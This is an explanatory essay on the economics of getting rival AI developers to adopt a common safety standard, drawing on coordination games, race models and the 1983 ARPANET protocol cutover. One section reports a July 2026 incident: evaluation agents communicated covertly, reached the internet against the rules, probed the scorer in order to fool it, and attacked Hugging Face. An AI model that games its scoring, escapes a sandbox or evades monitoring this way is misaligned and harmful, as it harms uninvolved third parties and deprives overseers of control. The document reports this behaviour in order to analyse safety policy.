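# Forcing competing AI developers to adopt a common safety standard

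## What is being asked of AI developers

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and each decides largely for itself how to test and secure its models and what to tell outsiders when something goes wrong. During 2026, governments, researchers and several of the companies' chief executives called for a common safety standard, meaning a single written set of requirements for all covered developers on testing, securing, reporting on and auditing advanced AI models. Each developer would have to spend money and time to comply, while much of the benefit would go to people outside the company. Telecommunications and computing firms have faced changes with the same split between who pays and who benefits, and some of those changes happened only after someone imposed a deadline.

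### Standards and migrations

A standard is a written specification that many parties agree or are required to meet. It may set the pitch of a screw thread or the load that a bridge must bear. A migration is a move by many independent parties from an old technology or practice to a new one. Migrations are hard because a firm can order its own staff to change but not its competitors.

A compatibility standard lets products from different makers work together. Household plugs are one example, and communication protocols, the rules computers use to exchange data, are another. Anyone who adopts the common plug benefits immediately, because it fits every socket in the country, and benefits more as more buildings install that socket. Economists call this a network effect. It does not guarantee that everyone will switch, but those who do not switch when others have are usually worse off.

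A safety standard gives its adopters much less. A factory that fits a filter to its chimney pays for the filter, but the people downwind get the cleaner air, and the factory's machines run no better. A competitor that goes without a filter can charge less. The factory's owner may get something back through fewer lawsuits or a better reputation, but rarely as much as the filter is worth to the neighbours.

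Some standards both make products work together and protect third parties. An encryption protocol, for example, has to match at both ends of the line, and it also protects third parties whose data passes along it. A common safety standard for AI would mainly protect third parties. One developer's model runs just as well whether or not a rival has tested its own, so a developer that rejects the standard doesn't lose compatibility with anything.

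Migrations also differ in their timetables. A flag day is a single date on which everyone must switch because the old and new systems do not work together. Sweden had one in September 1967, when all its drivers moved from the left side of the road to the right. A phased sunset is a schedule that makes the old technology steadily less usable until it is no longer accepted. A bank phasing out paper cheques might charge for them one year, cap their value the next and then stop accepting them. AI developers have no technical need to switch on the same day, since a tested model and an untested one can run side by side. A shared date would reassure each company that its rivals are taking on the same burden at the same time. A phased schedule is also possible, for example with reporting duties first and audits once enough auditors exist.

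### The developers and their own rules

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others are Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek.

Many of these companies have published safety frameworks, their own rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do without human help, listed twelve developers with such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic follows its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote as version 3.0 in February 2026. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a short list of capabilities that could cause severe harm, including biological and chemical ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company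 to identify the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks and to prepare safeguards for them.

The frameworks differ in their details, and each company can rewrite its own. Law has begun to cover some of the same issues. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document explaining how its practices align with a Californian transparency act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But a developer's own framework is still the main statement of what it will do about the gravest risks, and OpenAI describes its framework that way.

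### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent (a model that can act on a computer as well as produce text) must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that agents stuck on such tasks rarely gave up. Although no person had directed them to, the agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, got from there to the open internet, and between 11 and 13 July compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging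 Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to join the attack on a real company. OpenAI attributed the attack chiefly to agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions online. To the outside researchers, it seemed to come mainly from an effort to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that agents with impossible tasks could fool it. In both explanations, the agents were pursuing a test score.

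Detection was slow. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July, according to its longer technical report. As early as late May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. OpenAI already monitored its models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that the system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is OpenAI's alone and was made in hindsight, and confirming the company's claims was outside the researchers' brief.

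OpenAI's accident led to calls for rules on all AI developers partly because it hurt Hugging Face, which had no part in the test and no way to check OpenAI's sandbox. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, described the episode as the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out by itself.

Other developers had similar trouble to OpenAI's. The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. By the end of September, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed that models had escaped their test environments, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Better rules at OpenAI alone would therefore leave much of the problem in place, though these counts cannot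 show which developer is the safest because they depend on what companies chose to look for and disclose.

As a remedy, OpenAI paused part of its training and moved staff to security work. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". A company that accepts such delays while its rivals carry on may lose ground to them, a worry that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had raised by the end of July.

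Soon afterwards, on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the incident in an essay that the law firm Holland & Knight has analysed. He proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-level access, and that frontier companies in democratic countries then coordinate on common safety standards. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his call for a slower pace. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not, arguing that laboratories already have strong reasons to move safely. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accepted the need for guardrails but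 objected to who would write them; he accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

### What a common safety standard would contain

There is no agreed text yet, but four elements recur in the proposals of autumn 2026: tests before release, security controls, incident reporting and qualifications for auditors.

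Testing is the most familiar demand. Anthropic has shown members of Congress a draft federal bill that would require the largest developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and submit to regular review by registered outside evaluators. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would apply to developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The developer would pay for the computing power and the specialists. Testing would also delay releases, which may well cost the developer more when a rival is about to release a competing product. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects that most of the money for a shared testing body would have to come from industry. Customers would gain from knowing what they are buying, but the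 larger gain would go to people who never buy from the developer, because a dangerous model might otherwise help someone attack their bank or hospital.

Tests before release would not have been enough in July, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove the attack, and the harm occurred during a test. Experts advising the governor of California seem to have had this kind of case in mind. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports their recommendation that independent testing and verification continue throughout training, development and deployment.

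Security controls apply before a model's release as well as after it. A standard might require measures like those OpenAI adopted in its repairs, which include stricter isolation of sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access, and monitoring of every training run and evaluation in which a model above a certain capability can use tools. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These measures take engineering time and computing power, and they slow research. OpenAI benefits considerably from them, since the same agents also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, but Hugging Face would also have benefited without contributing anything. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, Google DeepMind acknowledges that its security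 measures deliver their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly.

Incident reporting takes comparatively little staff and equipment, but a developer risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit. Reports let victims close the security hole and let other developers check their own systems for the same fault. An OpenAI model broke into an Australian government health statistics portal in June 2026. The company had no duty to report the breach and did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a generic address whose inbox staff check once a day. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) describes the government's response, a plan for compulsory breach reports and independent evaluation. Another argument for applying the duty to all developers is that one that reports candidly while others keep quiet will look like the most dangerous.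 Wijk and colleagues said they had worried, while drafting their findings, that they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

An audit is of little use if the auditor lacks the skill to find a problem or the independence to report it. California has passed a law creating a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) to certify auditors as well (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

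The July investigation helps show why the terms matter. The three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and took no fee, but they accepted free use of its models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the range of dates they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. They reported that, beyond what they had flagged, it removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they praised its openness. But their access depended on OpenAI's consent, and a less willing company could have refused. Under a common standard, developers would probably pay most of the auditors' fees, and auditors would pay to qualify and pass that cost on. Governments, insurers and customers would get reports they could rely on, and careful developers could use those reports to show that they are more careful than others, which is hard to prove now.

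In all four cases the developer pays first, though it may recover some of the money through higher prices. It also has its own reasons to avoid a disaster, but Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree about how much those reasons can be relied on. The record of 2026 favours Amodei's view, because at least four of the companies failed to keep their agents contained despite having strong reasons of their own to do so.

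Six US companies have signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence and agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). In November ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and the French developer Mistral, pledged in Paris to develop and adhere to common technical standards. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did the governments of the United States and China. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that nobody had made clear how the commitments would be enforced. A developer that breaks such a pledge, or never makes it, can go on training and selling its models. It remains an open question who could set and enforce a date by which all developers must comply.

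## Why rivals wait for each other

Firms that would all gain from a common standard can fail to adopt it for two reasons. Sometimes each firm would gladly adopt if it were sure the others would, but none wants to go first. Game theorists call this a coordination game. In other cases, which they call a prisoner's dilemma, a firm does better by staying out even when it knows that all its rivals have adopted. The two cases look alike from outside because no firm adopts, but they need different remedies. An agreed date can be enough for firms that are only waiting for each other, but a firm that profits from staying out will ignore the date unless it loses something by missing it.

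### Hockey helmets

In 1969, when few hockey players wore helmets, Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins was hit with a stick and suffered a brain injury. The economist Thomas Schelling opened *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) with *Newsweek*'s account of why other players still didn't wear helmets. Vanity was one reason. Many players also thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and some feared ridicule. One admitted that going bareheaded was foolish and said he did it because everyone else did. He added that if the league required helmets, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind". Another player, Don Awrey, announced that he would wear one from then on, whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that Boston's television viewers knew he did not.

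According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players who skate without helmets almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret. A newspaper column is weak evidence for how often such votes took place, but the claim agrees with what the player told *Newsweek*. The behaviour is also consistent, because a player's choice on the ice affects only his own safety and game, while his vote affects everyone's.

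The players' reasons create different strategic problems. Ridicule disappears once everyone wears a helmet, so players who fear only ridicule just need to start together. But if playing without a helmet gives a player an edge, he will want to take his off again as soon as the others have put theirs on. Schelling made the same distinction more generally. Some improvements sustain themselves once people reach them, or once everyone confidently expects them. Others need coercion, an enforceable contract, a central decision, or some way to make each person's choice depend on everybody else's.

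When there are more than two parties, it also matters how many have to join. Schelling asked how large a group must be before its members gain from restraint while everyone else carries on as before. Whalers who keep to a quota gain nothing if enough other ships hunt without limit, so the quota's success depends on how many ships stay outside it. The whales that members spare are also left for outsiders to catch. Whalers who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to spread the cost, and ships that use the light without paying do them no harm. A common safety standard for AI has parts of both kinds. A shared testing institute would be like the lighthouse, since a few large developers could pay for it and let the rest benefit. Limits on dangerous training runs are closer to the whaling quota, because one careless developer could cause the accident that all the others had limited their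 own training to prevent.

Schelling added that a rule can change what a choice means. A baseball player who chooses to wear a batting helmet may look cowardly, but nobody did once helmets were compulsory. Compulsory incident reporting might similarly remove the stigma of disclosing incidents.

### When waiting is the whole problem

Economists have analyzed the coordination game in detail for compatibility standards. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) found that an industry cannot get stuck with an inferior standard when a better one is available if its firms have the same preferences and complete information.

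Suppose that firms decide in turn whether to switch to a common standard, and that each would be better off if all switched. If the others have switched, the last firm will too, because staying behind would leave it incompatible with everyone. The firm before it can predict this, so it also switches. The same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, back to the first, which can switch without fear of ending up alone.

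Firms stop following one another to a new standard when they are unsure what the others want. Two firms might both gain from switching together, though neither gains enough to risk switching alone. Each would follow if the other moved, but neither can tell whether its rival would do the same or would never leave the old standard, so each waits for the other to go first. Economists use the term excess inertia for a group's failure to switch when all its members would be better off if all switched.

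Talking can overcome this kind of inertia. Both firms want the change, so neither has a reason to lie about it, and they may only need to meet and state their preferences. Talking helps less when interests differ. A firm that prefers the old standard, but would reluctantly follow if its rivals left it, has good reason to declare that it will never switch, since the threat may keep the others from switching. Talking also doesn't cover anyone's costs, so if a firm would lose money by complying even after all its rivals had complied, they learn little from its promise to comply.

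Firms also hesitate because of the customers and equipment they already have. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, considered transitions that have to be gradual. Early adopters then bear a disproportionate share of the burden of temporary incompatibility, which again produces excess inertia. But an industry can also move too readily, because newcomers who choose the new technology may strand users of the old one.

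Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, brought network effects into the analysis of competition between firms. A company whose own network is already large has less to gain from compatibility, because a common standard would give smaller rivals' customers the benefits of that network. But a company that owns a new technology may pay early users to adopt it and recover the money once the network has grown. Nobody owns a safety standard in that sense, so nobody has the same commercial reason to pay the first developers that adopt it.

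Some economists doubt that industries often get stuck, since firms can sell converters between rival formats and large users can coordinate among themselves. Their objection is strongest where compatibility is easy to arrange. It applies less to AI safety, where the main disadvantage of going first is the time and money spent on precautions, which a converter can't remove.

### A worked example

Two developers, A and B, are each deciding whether to adopt a standard. The payoffs below are invented and could be in any unit of profit. They describe two standards that differ only in what happens to a holdout, a party that has not adopted the standard when the others have.

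| Outcome for one developer | Safety standard | Compatibility standard |
|---|---|---|
| Neither developer adopts | 0 | 0 |
| Both adopt | 6 | 6 |
| It adopts alone | −10 | −10 |
| It alone stays out | 9 | −5 |

If developer B adopts the safety standard, developer A gets a payoff of 6 by adopting it too and 9 by staying out. If B stays out, A gets minus 10 by adopting and 0 by staying out. Staying out is therefore better for A whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both stay out and get 0, although each would get 6 if both adopted.

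An enforcer can set a deadline for adoption and penalise developers that miss it. Once both developers have adopted, leaving would raise a developer's payoff from 6 to 9, so any penalty above 3 is enough to keep it in. Adopting alone would lower a developer's payoff by 10, so a developer that expects to be alone will prefer any penalty smaller than that. An enforcer that approaches developers one at a time may therefore have to threaten the first with a penalty more than three times as large as the one that would keep both in. A simultaneous deadline needs a smaller penalty because neither developer has to adopt alone.

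The smaller penalty of 4 still depends on trust, because A prefers to adopt if B adopts (6 against 5) but to stay out if B stays out (minus 4 against minus 10). The penalty has turned the dilemma into a coordination game, so A has to judge what B will do. If q is A's estimate of the chance that B adopts, adopting gives A an expected 6q − 10(1 − q) and staying out gives 9q minus the penalty. A therefore adopts if q exceeds (10 − penalty)/7. With a penalty of 4, A must be about 86 per cent sure that B will adopt, while with a penalty of 8, about 29 per cent is enough. Even with a common date, the penalty has to be larger when developers trust one another less.

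A far-sighted developer might go first under a penalty smaller than 10. If A is certain that B faces a penalty above 3 and will follow at once, A can expect 6 rather than minus 10. This is the same backward reasoning that Farrell and Saloner use. But B may take a year to follow, and during that year B earns the holdout's profits while A bears the costs. A contract that takes effect only when both have signed would also spare A from going alone, but each could still gain 3 by breaking it later.

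Under the compatibility standard, a lone holdout gets minus 5 because its product no longer works with anyone else's. If B adopts, A prefers to adopt too, since that gives it 6, and it needs no penalty to stay in. Both may still remain at 0 for fear of moving alone, but an agreed date is enough to get both to adopt, and neither gains by breaking the agreement afterwards. A only needs to believe that the chance of B keeping to the date is above 10/21, or about 48 per cent. This assumes that the holdout really does lose its connections. A date has much less effect where the old system keeps working for those who stay behind, as it did after the arrival of IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses.

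### A model of the AI race

The example assumes its payoffs. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) tried to derive how much safety competing teams would choose if the first to build a very powerful AI took the prize.

In their model, each of n teams has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins the race. Skill largely decides the race when μ is large, but a team can win by skipping precautions when μ is small. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If the winner succeeds, a loser's payoff depends on the "enmity" between teams, e. The loser gets 1 at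 an enmity of 0, when it does not mind who wins, and 0 at an enmity of 1, when a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case out of n in which it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(e × n). If that fraction is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety.

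Two teams with μ and enmity both at 1 will therefore choose a safety level of one half, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster. That chance rises to 80 per cent with five teams, and falls to zero with two teams and half the enmity. In each case all the teams choose the same safety level, so cutting precautions gives no team an advantage. If the two fully hostile teams both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would double from a quarter to a half. Like the hockey players, they would gain from a rule that bound them both.

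The authors were surprised to find that the risk can rise when teams know more about one another. For two fully hostile teams with μ at 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster when nobody knows any capabilities, 33 per cent when each team knows its own, and about 42 per cent when everyone knows everyone's. A team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, and only a team with a comfortable lead can be careful without losing it. At low enmity, however, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. Adding teams also usually increases the danger, but if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough, extra teams can lower the risk by making a highly capable team more likely to win.

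In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing who is ahead is dangerous, which complicates a safety standard that relies on disclosure. A standard could still require developers to report their safeguards and accidents without publishing how close they are to a rival. This separation is harder for tests before release, because they reveal capability as well as safety. Armstrong and colleagues also recognised that secrecy can prevent the trust that teams need for an agreement.

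The model describes one race with one winner, which frontier developers may not face. They release one AI model after another, and a company that comes second with one can lead with the next. The model also leaves out customers who refuse unsafe products and courts that award damages. It shows how competition can lead teams to drop precautions even when every team would be better off keeping them, but its percentages are not estimates of the actual risk.

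### Changing the payoffs

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, accepted that AI companies could race to the bottom on safety. But they asked why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, mostly do not. They thought the most likely reason was that regulation, liability and market pressure make a drug company bear much of the cost of a dangerous product. If so, the risk of a race to the bottom in AI comes from the lack of similar pressure from customers and courts, and people can change those incentives.

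They named five conditions that favour cooperation, and each corresponds to part of the example above. Larger shared gains from cooperating raise the 6. Less exposure for a company that cooperates alone brings the minus 10 closer to zero. A smaller reward for exploiting others' restraint lowers the 9, and larger shared losses when nobody cooperates lower the 0. Greater trust raises q without changing the payoffs. If enough customers refused to buy from a developer that had not adopted the standard, the lone holdout might earn 5 instead of 9. Once both developers had adopted the standard, each would then prefer to keep it, even without a regulator.

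Askell and colleagues suggested that companies correct mistaken beliefs about AI development, work together on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight and create rewards for meeting safety standards. Companies could cooperate on safety and still compete on research. Askell and colleagues also doubted that being first is always worth much. A later entrant can learn from the leader's research and may face clearer rules, and some studies find that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If that is true of AI, each developer has less to lose by taking its time.

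They did not claim the existing incentives were strong enough. Buyers can't easily tell how safe a complex model is, so they cannot pay more for a safer one. Many of the people an accident hurts are not customers. A company can also pay damages only up to what it owns, so it has too little reason to worry about the largest disasters. They therefore reply to the race model that developers can escape the dilemma if somebody changes the payoffs. For the drug companies, regulators and courts made much of that change.

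### Which game AI developers are in

One of the five conditions, shared losses, supports an argument that AI developers are not in a dilemma. A serious accident at one company could lead to public anger at the whole industry and strict regulation of it, and a catastrophe would harm everyone. On this view, each developer has its own reasons to be careful, and a common date for adopting the standard would be enough.

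In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when shared losses have that effect. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline path to AGI and a faster, riskier one. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either takes the faster path, both lose c. A country that stays on the baseline while its rival speeds up arrives first with probability x, which is less than one half.

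Speeding up against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's chance of being first from one half to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than the shared cost c, and in a coordination game if it is smaller. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter, the gain is 2, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when c is 1 and a coordination game when c is 3.

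Even a large shared harm, c, does not guarantee caution. Once one country speeds up, both will face c whatever the other does, so the other may as well speed up too. In this model, the prospect of a catastrophe can deter a country from accelerating first, but not from following. This result assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if it did. They also wrote about governments, which they assumed could direct their companies. Competing firms have less control over their surroundings, though a government can restrain them in ways that nobody can restrain a great power.

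Adopting the safety standard protects a developer from accidents it might cause itself, but not from those its rivals might cause. In the example, suppose that any accident costs each developer 40, and that a developer has a 5 per cent chance of causing one if it stays out and no chance if it adopts. Adopting then saves a developer an expected 2, whatever its rival does. The advantage of being the only one to stay out falls from 3 to 1, so the dilemma remains. If the chance of an accident is 10 per cent, the saving is 4, which is enough to keep both developers in once they have adopted but not enough to make either go first. A developer would adopt alone only if the chance were above 25 per cent.

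A developer's own precautions don't prevent accidents at a rival. If it fears those accidents, it has a reason to want the rival held to a safety standard, but no further reason to adopt one alone. A chief executive can therefore sincerely believe that a disaster at any company would hurt the whole industry, call for a common standard, and still decline to follow it unless rivals do too.

The events of 2026 mostly fit that pattern. Several chief executives endorsed a slower pace or common standards, but Anthropic's February 2026 policy had dropped its promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate in cases where it lacked a clear lead over competitors. OpenAI did pause part of its training after the Hugging Face incident, but by then it had suffered an accident of its own, so its pause is weak evidence of what a developer would do to prevent a first accident.

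Other explanations fit the same behaviour. A leading company might support a common standard because compliance would burden smaller rivals more, which is roughly what Gomez of Cohere suspected. A developer might also take too few precautions because it underestimates the danger, regardless of its rivals. Askell and colleagues raised this possibility, and it seems to partly explain what happened at OpenAI, which was not monitoring its agents' reasoning in the July tests. Independent testing would help more than penalties, which do little when a company doesn't know it is taking a risk.

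Repeated dealings might also ease the dilemma. Developers release new models repeatedly, so each could threaten to abandon a standard if any other cheated. Abraham and colleagues found that this kind of threat can sustain cooperation if the parties value future gains enough and can detect cheating. Cooperation becomes harder to sustain when the parties think a decisive breakthrough is near, since whoever makes it may no longer need the others' goodwill. Several leading developers say they expect very powerful systems within a few years, so repeated dealings are a weak basis for a standard.

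On balance, a common safety standard looks more like a prisoner's dilemma than a coordination game, though probably not in all its parts. If nearly every developer reported its incidents, silence might look suspicious, and the remaining developers might find it easier to report than to explain why they hadn't. Tighter security protects the developer that pays for it as well as others. But a developer that delays a finished model for tests can lose customers to a rival that skips the tests. Six companies have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. If all six do so with no penalty for failing, that will be some evidence that an agreed date may be enough for that part of a standard. Developers would find it much harder to follow a rule that kept a finished model off the market while a competitor sold one.

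## What makes a deadline binding

In the worked example, every developer that stayed out was certain to be penalised. Real deadlines are less certain, because an enforcer that promises to penalise whoever misses the date may find the penalty too damaging to impose when the date arrives. A firm deciding whether to migrate therefore has to judge how likely the enforcer is to carry out its threat.

### A model of a deadline

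A firm will migrate if doing so would cost it less than the loss from a cut-off multiplied by the probability it assigns to enforcement. If migrating would cost 10 and losing its service would cost 40, the firm will migrate once it believes that enforcement is more than 25 per cent likely.

The loss depends on how quickly the firm could recover. A firm that can migrate within a week of losing its service risks only a week's business, so it may prefer to wait and see.

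Cutting firms off also hurts the enforcer, which may lose revenue or face angry users and politicians. Suppose there are 100 firms, and the enforcer will cut off those that fail to comply only if there are 20 or fewer of them. If every firm thinks enforcement is 30 per cent likely, they all comply, and the enforcer has nobody to cut off. If every firm thinks it is 20 per cent likely, none complies, and the enforcer backs down. The firms' belief is self-fulfilling in both cases, and it is the only thing that differs between them.

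The cost of complying usually differs between firms. Suppose the costs of 100 firms are spread evenly from 0 to 20. If firms see a 25 per cent chance that the deadline will be enforced, only the 50 with costs below 10 comply. The other 50 are too many to cut off, so the enforcer backs down. If firms put the chance at 40 per cent, all those with costs below 16 comply, leaving 20, and the enforcer goes ahead. The deadline is therefore enforced only if firms already believe the chance of enforcement is at least 40 per cent.

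An enforcer can lower this threshold. If a better replacement halves every firm's cost, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. If the enforcer can bear to cut off 50 firms, it falls to 25 per cent. Exempting the 15 firms with the highest costs would lower it to about 33 per cent, but other firms may then hope for an exemption too, and a firm that expects one has no reason to hurry. Exemptions therefore work best when they are short and hard to get.

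When a firm visibly adopts the standard, the enforcer has one fewer firm to cut off, so the others find the threat more believable. Postponing the deadline for everyone, as the US Congress did with the end of analogue television in 2009, gives firms a reason to doubt the next one.

The model gives five conditions for a binding deadline:

1. The enforcer controls something that holdouts need, so that losing it would cost them more than migrating.
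2. The enforcer can see who has moved, because a holdout that can pass as compliant has little to fear.
3. A working replacement exists, at a cost that most firms can meet before the date.
4. The enforcer can bear the cost of cutting off the holdouts that are likely to remain.
5. Holdouts have no easy way round the cut-off, because a cheap detour limits what they can lose.

Strength in one condition can sometimes make up for weakness in another. A 5 per cent chance of losing 400 is enough to make a firm switch if switching costs it 10. But if a workaround costs 5, the firm will choose that instead, even when enforcement is certain. And no threat can make firms switch to a replacement that doesn't work.

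### The ARPANET in 1983

The US government paid for the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet that linked computers at universities, military bases and defence contractors. Each computer, or host, sent its traffic through a packet switch. The Defense Communications Agency (DCA) managed the network, and the engineering company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) ran the switches under contract. A site could keep whatever software it liked on its own computers, but the DCA decided what the switches would carry.

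ARPANET hosts exchanged data using a protocol called NCP, which could not handle newer networks that used radio and satellite links. Its replacement, TCP/IP, could connect them all. Sites that only needed to reach other ARPANET hosts gained little from the new protocol at first, but they still had to switch. Haughney (1980) told sites in the *ARPANET Newsletter* that the Office of the Secretary of Defense had directed the change and that they might want to start budgeting for the software. In March 1981 he gave the cut-off date as 1 January 1983 and added that "it will be enforced".

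Sites had some reason to believe him. The DCA had set an earlier cut-off of 1 January 1981, after which the switches would accept only a longer form of message header. In October 1980 it circulated a list of more than 50 hosts that were not ready and warned that they would have no service. By March Haughney had reported a successful cutover, although a few sites still had only partial support in June and could not reach some parts of the network. He had less success getting sites to report who used their terminal ports. He threatened to disable the ports in August 1981 if sites had not reported, and in September he repeated the threat with a new date.

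Postel (1981) set out the plan for the change in *NCP/TCP transition plan*. Each organisation had to start work on its own hosts by January 1982, and the last was to finish in November, two months before the cut-off. Hosts could run both protocols in the meantime, so a site that moved early could still communicate with the others. Postel also arranged relay computers that had both protocols, so that a user on a host with only one could log in to a relay and connect from there to the destination.

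The relays made it safer to switch early, but they could also have let holdouts delay indefinitely. Postel planned to close them on the day NCP ended. He also worried about overloading them, and estimated the load by multiplying the number of NCP-only hosts by the number of TCP-only hosts. An even split of 200 hosts would produce a load of 10,000, but he expected a peak of 3,825 because most hosts would run both protocols. He called the calculation "rather speculative".

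Before the cut-off, the DCA announced trials in the newsletter. The switches would refuse NCP traffic for four hours on 1 October 1982, a full day on 15 November, and two more days in mid-December. A host that tried to use NCP would receive a code meaning that the network's managers had prohibited the communication. The notices added that the switches would block NCP permanently in the same way from January. At Carnegie Mellon University, Wactlar (1982), in *Arpanet Protocol Thread*, warned users which services they would lose. Such a trial is easy for an enforcer to run because service returns within hours or days. It shows sites that the enforcer can cut them off and which of their programs still depend on the old protocol.

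Outsiders could also check whether a site had switched, so they did not have to rely on its word. On 7 December 1982, Smallberg tried to connect to the hosts in the network's official table and recorded which of them accepted the new protocol, TCP (*Who talks TCP?*).

The condition least fully met was having a working replacement. In an email digest that December, Johnson and Muuss (1982) passed on word from the DCA that the date was "rock solid". In the same digest, Digital Equipment Corporation, whose computers many sites used, said it was still preparing to send out a test version of TCP/IP for one of its main operating systems. It warned that the software might fall short of a field-tested product.

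On New Year's Day, an engineer named Andrew Malis sat in the network's operations centre and turned off NCP for each host that lacked permission to keep it. In an email thread titled *Question*, Malis (2020) recalled taking calls from unhappy site managers, telling them how to apply for more time, and switching NCP back on for those who got it. He remembered the research agency DARPA deciding who qualified, but newsletters from the time show that the DCA's programme office decided.

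Sites experienced the change very differently. Braden, in *the Jan 1 1983 cutover to TCP/IP on the ARPAnet*, remembered it as almost a non-event at the University of California, Los Angeles, where his own version of TCP/IP had been running for years. At another Californian institute, the operations manager worked around the clock for several days to fix the software on his Digital machines. Natalie (2018), in *ARPAnet converted to TCP/IP*, called it "sort of a soft change over", although his own system had crashed repeatedly during his team's preparations.

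A site that wanted to keep NCP had to justify its request, give a schedule for converting and list the hosts it needed to reach. On 13 January the newsletter published 44 exempt addresses, two of them test ports. Most exemptions were due to end on 1 February and the last dated ones on 1 May, while one had no known end date. The list included computers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, as well as the machine the Network Information Center had used to email everyone the warnings.

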